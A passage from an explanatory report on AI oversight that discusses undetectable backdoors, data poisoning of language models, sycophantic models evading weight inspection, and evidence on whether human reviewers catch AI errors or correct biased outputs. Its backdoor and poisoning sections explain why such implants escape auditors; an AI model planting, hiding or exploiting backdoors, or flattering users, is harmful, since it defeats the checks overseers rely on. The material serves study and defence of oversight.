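One of the group's failures matters more for oversight. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning it flatters its users. Astra could tell once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show the words a model draws on as it processes a text. The paper also cautions that an edit that raises a test score may come from trial and error rather than an understanding of the weights.

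*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several leading models on 42 tasks of this kind, with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall. The best models could read small networks and write working ones, but they could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) confirms that leading models can read a network's input layer, the easiest to interpret because its weights connect directly to known inputs. Qwen 3.8 Max is about 140 million times the size of the game network. If reviewers cannot yet spot flattery, which affects many answers, they are unlikely to spot a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

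### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools may not solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can escape any practical inspection. Their attacker trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can get any output they want by altering an input very slightly. For everyone else, the model behaves normally. In their example, a bank's supplier secretly sells customers a way to get any loan approved. The city's supplier could likewise sell fraudulent applicants a small change to the stated rent that guarantees a low score.

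"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, which apply to different auditors. The first covers any classifier, but only when the auditor can query the model without seeing inside it. If digital signatures are secure, as much of the internet already assumes, no practical search will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A city could test the backdoored model on a million old applications and find no sign of the backdoor. This result does not cover an auditor who has the weights, so openness could still help.

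The second result covers that auditor, but only for two simple kinds of model. One is trained with a method called Random Fourier Features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. Both start from randomly drawn numbers. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with how those numbers are drawn. An auditor may examine the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still be unable to distinguish the model from one trained without tampering.

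"Unable" here means that no algorithm can do it in a feasible time. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems can't be solved efficiently. For the first kind of model, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it is sparse principal component analysis, finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Most cryptographers would accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

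The theorem does not show that any model in use has a backdoor, or that an attacker could hide one from someone who has the weights of an ordinary large language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. That conclusion is fair for auditors who see only outputs, but it goes further than what they proved for auditors who have the weights. Their practical advice is sounder: anyone who uses a model from a supplier they don't trust should assume that it may contain a backdoor. The theorem also does not apply to accidental faults, such as the city's skewed fraud records, which nobody is trying to hide.

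### How little bad data it takes

The attacker in the theorem controls the training. Someone who can only slip documents into the training data has less power, but that attack is much easier to attempt because developers collect a lot of text from the public internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

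The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of bad documents that an attacker needed fell to about a forty-third. This makes reading random samples much less likely to turn up a bad document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 bad documents are hidden among 100 million, a share of 0.0005%. Reviewers who read 100,000 documents at random, which would take one person about a working year at a minute each, would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one bad document. If the collection grows 43-fold and the number of bad documents stays at 500, that chance falls to about 1%. The reviewers would also have to recognise the document as harmful.

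Souly and colleagues' largest model was small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for models with trillions of parameters. But they saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the kind of further training that the city does with its old case files. Human review is more promising for fine-tuning data because the city has tens of thousands of files rather than billions of documents, and its staff could read a good part of them.

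Backdoors planted this way may also be easier to expose than those in the theorem. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels (the answers) attached to poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no working backdoor that the defender could not learn.

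But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights do not provide. These usually come from red-teaming or from investigating a past attack. The proof covers working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also does not apply to an attacker who tampers with the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, or writes the backdoor directly into the weights. The city therefore has good reason to keep logs of suspicious cases, since they may be the only examples an investigator gets.

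### Partial answers

Developers can record where each part of the training data came from and when they collected it. If someone later discovers that a website carried poisoned documents, the developer can use these records to find out which models were trained on them, and so can outsiders if the records are public. But the records don't show whether a document is harmful, and a respectable site can carry a harmful page. Outsiders also can't trace the data behind most well-known open models, because the developers publish little about it.

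A developer can sign a release by using a secret key to produce a signature for the file of weights. Anyone who downloads the file can then check that it hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it. The city could use the signature to prove that it had downloaded the same weights that outside auditors examined. The city's further training would invalidate that signature, so its version would need a new one.

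A signature also cannot show that the signer is honest, and in the xz attack the signer was the attacker. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund's announcement the same day, warned that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could easily have altered older releases too.

Reproducible training addresses this weakness. If a developer publishes the code, data and settings, someone else can repeat the training and compare the weights. A mismatch would show that the published materials did not produce the published model, much as the xz release package did not match its repository. After the xz backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository. But compiling xz takes minutes, while repeating the training of a large model costs about as much as the original run. Small differences in how computers round and order their calculations can also change the weights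 slightly, so they may not match exactly even if the developer published the right code, data and settings. And if the published data contain poisoned documents, the retrained model will have the backdoor too.

A person who repeats the training with the developer's random numbers will reproduce any undetectable backdoor and conclude that nothing is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. The developer could then prove mathematically that they followed the agreed procedure, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

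All of this assumes the client knows which procedure to ask for. A city that hires a supplier for its expertise usually lets the supplier choose, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case to future work. The city could try to disable a backdoor without finding it by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each application before scoring it can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but only if the city knows roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the city adds can make larger changes.

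## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors that inspecting the weights and data misses, but they also change correct outputs. Whether review helps depends on how often they do each.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

For yes-or-no decisions, three rates determine the result. The error rate, e, is the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and the false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. With only two possible answers, a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it. Out of N cases, review removes N × e × d errors and adds N × (1 − e) × f new ones, so the total falls only if

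e / (1 − e) > f / d

Human reviewers can add more errors than they remove when an AI system is rarely wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, and that its reviewers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs. They correct 120 of the 200 errors and spoil 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so the total rises from 200 errors to 570. These reviewers reduce the total only if the system gets more than about 7.7% of cases wrong. At an error rate of 10%, for example, they would reduce 1,000 errors to 850.

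The city's caseworkers are in a better position, because they read only the 1,000 applications with the highest scores. In the earlier example, 200 of those scores were wrong and the caseworkers caught 150, so e is 20% and d is 75%. Their review would reduce total errors as long as they wrongly released fewer than 150 of the 800 rightly flagged applicants.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they often aren't. If a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a wrongly changed output, review reduces total harm when e / (1 − e) is greater than f / (k × d). In the example with 10,000 cases, this requires k to be above 4.1. A missed cancer is surely more than four times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, so doctors can sensibly accept many false alarms. The right weighting is much less obvious between six weeks without housing benefit and an undetected fraud.

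Checking also takes up reviewers' time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates a break-even error rate that counts only this drawback of checking. In its example, checking all the figures in a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. The AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. A quick check may therefore be worthwhile where a full one would take too long.

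Some models of review leave out false overrides. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that reviewers either correct an AI error or let it through, and never damage a correct output. Under that assumption, even bad reviewers cannot make the AI's output worse. The assumption is reasonable where a reviewer can check an answer conclusively, for example by adding up a column of figures, but not where the reviewer has to use judgment.

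### How suspicious a reviewer should be

A reviewer who changes fewer outputs will make fewer false overrides but miss more errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, to people who check AI outputs. The theory separates two things that a simple accuracy score combines: sensitivity, which is how well reviewers can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias, or the threshold, which is how readily they report an error when they see some sign of one.

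We can model a reviewer as feeling some level of suspicion about each output and overriding every output above a threshold. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, reviewers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct outputs have a sensitivity of about 1.9. The table shows the results at different thresholds with that sensitivity, for the same 10,000 cases with 200 errors.

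| Reviewer's threshold | AI errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: overrides on slight suspicion | 160 | About 1,420 | About 1,460 |
| As in the example | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| High: the best setting for a 2% error rate | 27 | 13 | 186 |

Even with the best threshold, these reviewers only reduce the damage from the equivalent of 200 errors to 186, because they have to ignore nearly everything that looks slightly wrong. Telling them to be more careful makes the total much worse if it only lowers their threshold. They need greater sensitivity, which might come from more skill or better information. With a sensitivity of 3 and the best threshold for it, the total would fall to about 109.

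Real reviewers may be less sensitive than those in the example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest. If they had overridden every rating they disagreed with and corrected every error they caught, the break-even error rate would have been 18.5%. About a quarter of the ratings in the experiment were wrong, so review would have helped there, but it would not help with a system that was wrong 10% of the time.

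Reviewers may not notice how little they detect, so their confidence is poor evidence that an output is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

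Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the theory to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can tell whether a caseworker who accepted a score missed an error. Benk (2026) points out that an analyst with a lower threshold of evidence for confirming the system's suspects is more likely to accuse an innocent person, even if overall accuracy stays high.

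### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers tend to detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The calculations so far don't account for this effect because they use a fixed detection rate.

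In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this also happens to specialists in their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half with cancer, into the workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of images. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, while the six missed 12% in the single session, where half the images showed cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work.

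The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. But laboratory experiments that change only the number of targets find the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, and the shift was not significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

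Someone who reviews a very accurate system adopts a higher threshold for flagging errors. This is partly sensible, because the table shows that a high threshold produces the lowest total when only 2% of outputs are wrong. Evans and colleagues also think that caution about rare events is usually wise. But a reviewer with a high threshold catches few errors, so if the city employs caseworkers mainly to protect honest applicants from wrong scores, they would provide little of that protection.

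Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each case whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Caseworkers seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to report borderline cases they would once have passed. Reviewers of a good AI system could likewise start overriding correct outputs. Most of these experiments involved searching images, and the results may differ for reading case files.

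*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining judgments from more people usually reduced missed targets, but it increased them in one experiment where 10% of the items were targets. The average person in that experiment missed more than half of the targets, so a larger group was more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

Improvements in AI therefore make review harder in two ways. First, if a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, e / (1 − e) falls by more than 80%, and the reviewers' ratio of f to d has to fall as much for review to remain worthwhile. Second, d tends to fall when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking very accurate output can cost more, not less. A system with fewer errors may still do less harm overall, even if review is worse.

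### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the experiments probably predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and all of the AI systems are old by now. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

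On average, people with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). But they did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. The two comparisons are useful for different questions. A hospital that wants to know whether AI will help its doctors should compare doctors with and without AI. To find out whether doctors are a safeguard, it should compare the AI with and without a doctor's review.

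The average also combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis found both results using the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

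Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible and fits signal detection theory, because someone who cannot tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the machine's verdict is correct. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes similar losses in radiology, baggage screening and face matching.

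When people used AI to create something, such as a text or image, the combination gained 0.19 standard deviations, though this estimate was based on 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. When they used it to choose between fixed options, the combination lost 0.27 standard deviations. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. Results also varied widely between studies, so a deployer cannot infer its own reviewers' effect from the average.

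Since 2023, AI systems have overtaken people at many more tasks, so more review should now fall in the group where people made results worse. Reviewers may still have an advantage when they know something the system doesn't. For example, a caseworker can phone an applicant and learn that a hospital stay caused a suspicious gap in income, which the file alone could not have shown. Most of the experiments gave people and the AI the same case to judge, so they provide little evidence about this kind of review.

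### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Averages over all cases don't show how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong, which is when review matters most. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 20% when they were wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

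Experience helped, but even the best group gave the right answer less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect how difficult particular images were. A wrong category on the scale also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. A separate simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline without AI, and accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with none.

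Language models introduced fluent written advice on any medical question. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary reference material scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much good advice, but the trial did not isolate how they responded when GPT-4 was wrong.

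*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. These physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got the advice unaltered. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

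Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians diagnose blood diseases before and after they saw a model's suggestions. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, but specialists did not. When the model had missed the correct diagnosis, the physicians' accuracy usually stayed the same or fell. The comparison was not randomised, and each physician saw only five cases.

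Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it, because people and models find the same cases difficult. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, and the AI produced suggestions in all of them but displayed them in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time if its suggestion was hidden and 55.8% of the time if it was visible. The 17-point difference could be due to chance in so small a study, but it is a better estimate of the harm from showing wrong suggestions than 55.8%.

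With the same assistant, doctors' three leading diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors had no reference material, and the study team included the company that makes the assistant. But the result illustrates why wrong advice alone is no reason to abandon AI. Doctors can gain overall from an AI that is right often enough, even though they follow some of its mistakes.

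The form of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

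Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's mistakes, but their figures only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the bare diagnosis and 80.0% with the ranked list. So the reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), although step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the bare diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for this.

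All these trials used models that are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, but the trials give no reason to expect doctors to catch a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

### Where people and AI did better together

The best clinical results come from tasks in which the AI points out something a doctor can then examine. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas and helped decide which images needed a second reader. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and did 44% fewer readings. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

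The extra cancers detected could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which rules out a substantial increase but does not establish a reduction. The trial has not shown whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

A colonoscopy trial with 685 patients had a similar result. Software that marked possible growths on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor can quickly check a marked spot by looking again, from another angle if necessary, and dismiss it if nothing is there. Someone who receives a plausible diagnosis in a paragraph of text can't check it as quickly.

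These trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. They are good evidence for using the AI, but they do not show how many of its errors the doctors caught, or whether it would have done better alone. They are also hard to compare with Dratsch's experiment, because the researchers there chose how often the AI was wrong, whereas in screening most images are normal and the AI is usually right about them.

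Another promising arrangement is to send people only the cases the AI marks as uncertain. In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose the AI could pick out 1,000 that contained 150 of its 200 errors. Equally accurate reviewers would correct 90 errors and spoil about 43 correct outputs, so the total would fall from 200 to about 153, instead of rising to 570. This works only if the AI can identify roughly which outputs are likely to be wrong. No one would review the other 50 errors.

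*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions selected in this way, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had right. The gain was 5.3 points on the questions it had wrong, which could be due to chance. When people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted the incorrect ones more often than not. Seeing the answers first made the reviewers less useful as an independent check, even though the selected questions gave them many errors to correct.

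### Measuring a city's reviewers

A deployer can estimate its own reviewers' rates instead of relying on those of radiologists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to assess oversight. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists. Or researchers can observe whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Only the second method measures d and f, but it is expensive, and its results may not apply to another office or a new version of the system.

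Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely mix cases with known answers into ordinary work. The city could do the same with old applications whose outcomes it now knows, attaching wrong scores to some of them. It would have to add these slowly, because a sudden run of wrong scores would make the caseworkers more alert than usual.

Estimating the detection rate takes far fewer files than estimating the false override rate. If caseworkers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to distinguish useful review from a formality. The false override rate may need to be very low for review to help. If the city asked its caseworkers to review all 20,000 scores, 2% of which were wrong, and they caught 60% of the errors, they would do more harm than good by wrongly changing more than 1.2% of the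 correct scores. Estimating a rate that small to within half its value would take more than a thousand correctly scored files.

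## Do openness and human review make decisions fairer?

Reviewers could catch most of a system's errors and still leave the process unfair if the remaining errors fall mainly on one group. To check for this, the city has to choose a measure of fairness, and the common measures conflict with one another.

### Three measures of fairness

Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group for investigation, such as 5% of applicants in each of two districts. Equal false positive rates mean that honest applicants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. Equal precision means that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. If 60% of the flagged applicants in one group have committed fraud, so have 60% in the other.

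Each measure has merits. An honest applicant would probably care most about the false positive rate, while an investigator deciding how seriously to take a flag would care about precision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes demographic parity as well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

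The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both were right, and Chouldechova showed that equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

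The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that commits fraud, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of fraudulent applicants whom the model misses. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). If its precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), there are (1 − PPV) / PPV honest people flagged for each fraudulent one. Dividing the number of honest people flagged by the number of honest people in the group, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

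FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only useful exception is a model that never flags an honest person. The table gives an example with two invented groups, whose fraud rates are set far higher than a real city's to keep the numbers simple.

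| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fraudulent applicants flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 50% | 20% |

An honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B, although the model is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of fraud. If the city required a false positive rate of 10% in both groups and kept precision at 60%, the model would catch only 15% of the fraud in group A, compared with 60% in group B. Alternatively, the city could give up equal precision.

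Inspection can show which fairness measure a developer chose, or that nobody chose one, but it cannot remove the conflict between measures. Amsterdam's officials faced the same choice when they tried to build a fair welfare model. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

Outsiders need more than the model's weights to see which measure of fairness the city chose. With the weights and a set of realistic applications, they can compare how often the model flags each group, as audits that measure a fairness gap do. To calculate precision, the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent, they also need the results of the investigations, which only the city has. False positive and false negative rates are harder to calculate because the city doesn't know how many of the applications it did not investigate were fraudulent. To estimate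 that number, it would have to investigate some unflagged applicants at random. Each group's base rate of fraud is also hard to measure, because the city's old files record fraud mainly where investigators looked.

### Professionals given a fair or a discriminatory AI

Human review could make decisions fairer if reviewers rejected biased recommendations and accepted fair ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

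The researchers recruited 528 people to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which stood in for job performance. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out those two characteristics lowered accuracy from roughly 92% to 85%.

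The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if their chosen applicant did well. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for every characteristic, so those with the generic AI could see that it gave a man two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers also warned them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most real reviewers get.

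The warning made no detectable difference, as the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they still preferred Germans but no longer preferred women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They rejected a lot of useful advice and still absorbed some of the bias, a worse result than simple automation bias would predict.

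Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that oversight did not prevent discrimination, and their results support that. Oversight may still have reduced discrimination. The generic AI strongly favored men, and people followed it only loosely, so they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, though the paper does not make that comparison. They also conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The professionals did act on their preferences, but they did so to the same extent whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The fair AI therefore didn't stop people from discriminating, but it also didn't help them discriminate more precisely, which had been one of the researchers' worries.

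Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for interviews and small workshops afterwards. They distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their job as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and when the company's interests conflicted with their idea of fairness, they put the company first. They thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

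Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole profession, but their answers suggest why a warning about discrimination may not be enough. A reviewer who thinks the employer wants the most profitable applicant has little reason to reject a biased recommendation that seems to identify that applicant. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends rules for overriding AI recommendations, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their possible biases.

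### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a field study of recruitment, found that people and AI together produced the most balanced results. It covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. They contacted about 1.35 million candidates for the jobs in the study. Since 2023, an AI system has shown them 100 recommended candidates at the start of each job. They can look through these or skip them, and then search the database themselves.

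The measure of fairness was a parity ratio, the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and 0.8 means a woman was 80% as likely to be contacted as a man. American regulators treat ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, although the rule has no special standing in Denmark.

| Who selected the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
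| AI alone (its top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all unchecked) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone, after skipping the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations (all candidates they contacted) | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found later by manual search | 0.876 |

The AI produced the least balanced list of candidates. Kaya and Bogers suggest this is because it learned from a period when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. Recruiters who reviewed the list made it more balanced, and those who then did their own searches improved the balance further. More careful attention seems to have helped. Among recruiters working without the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted.

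The gain from combining people and AI is less certain than the table suggests. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the job, so the jobs in the two groups differed. The AI's results suggest that this mattered. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where recruiters skipped them. The jobs in the combined group may therefore have been easier to fill in a balanced way before any recruiter got involved. The difference of about 0.03 between these two sets of jobs could account for much of the 0.041 gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The paper reports that gap as statistically significant but gives its size as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.813 and 0.876.

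The evidence that recruiters corrected the AI is stronger, because it compares their choices with the AI's on the same jobs. The AI's full list had a ratio of 0.659, its top recommendations 0.710, and the candidates recruiters picked from the list 0.791. Review therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the top recommendations and equality (a ratio of 1).

The overall ratio also hides large differences between occupations. Women were less likely than men to be contacted in 85% of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs. For executives, it was 1.39, in favour of women. Candidates were very slightly more likely to respond positively when the ratio was higher, so there was little sign that balance made the selections worse.

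### Why the two studies disagree

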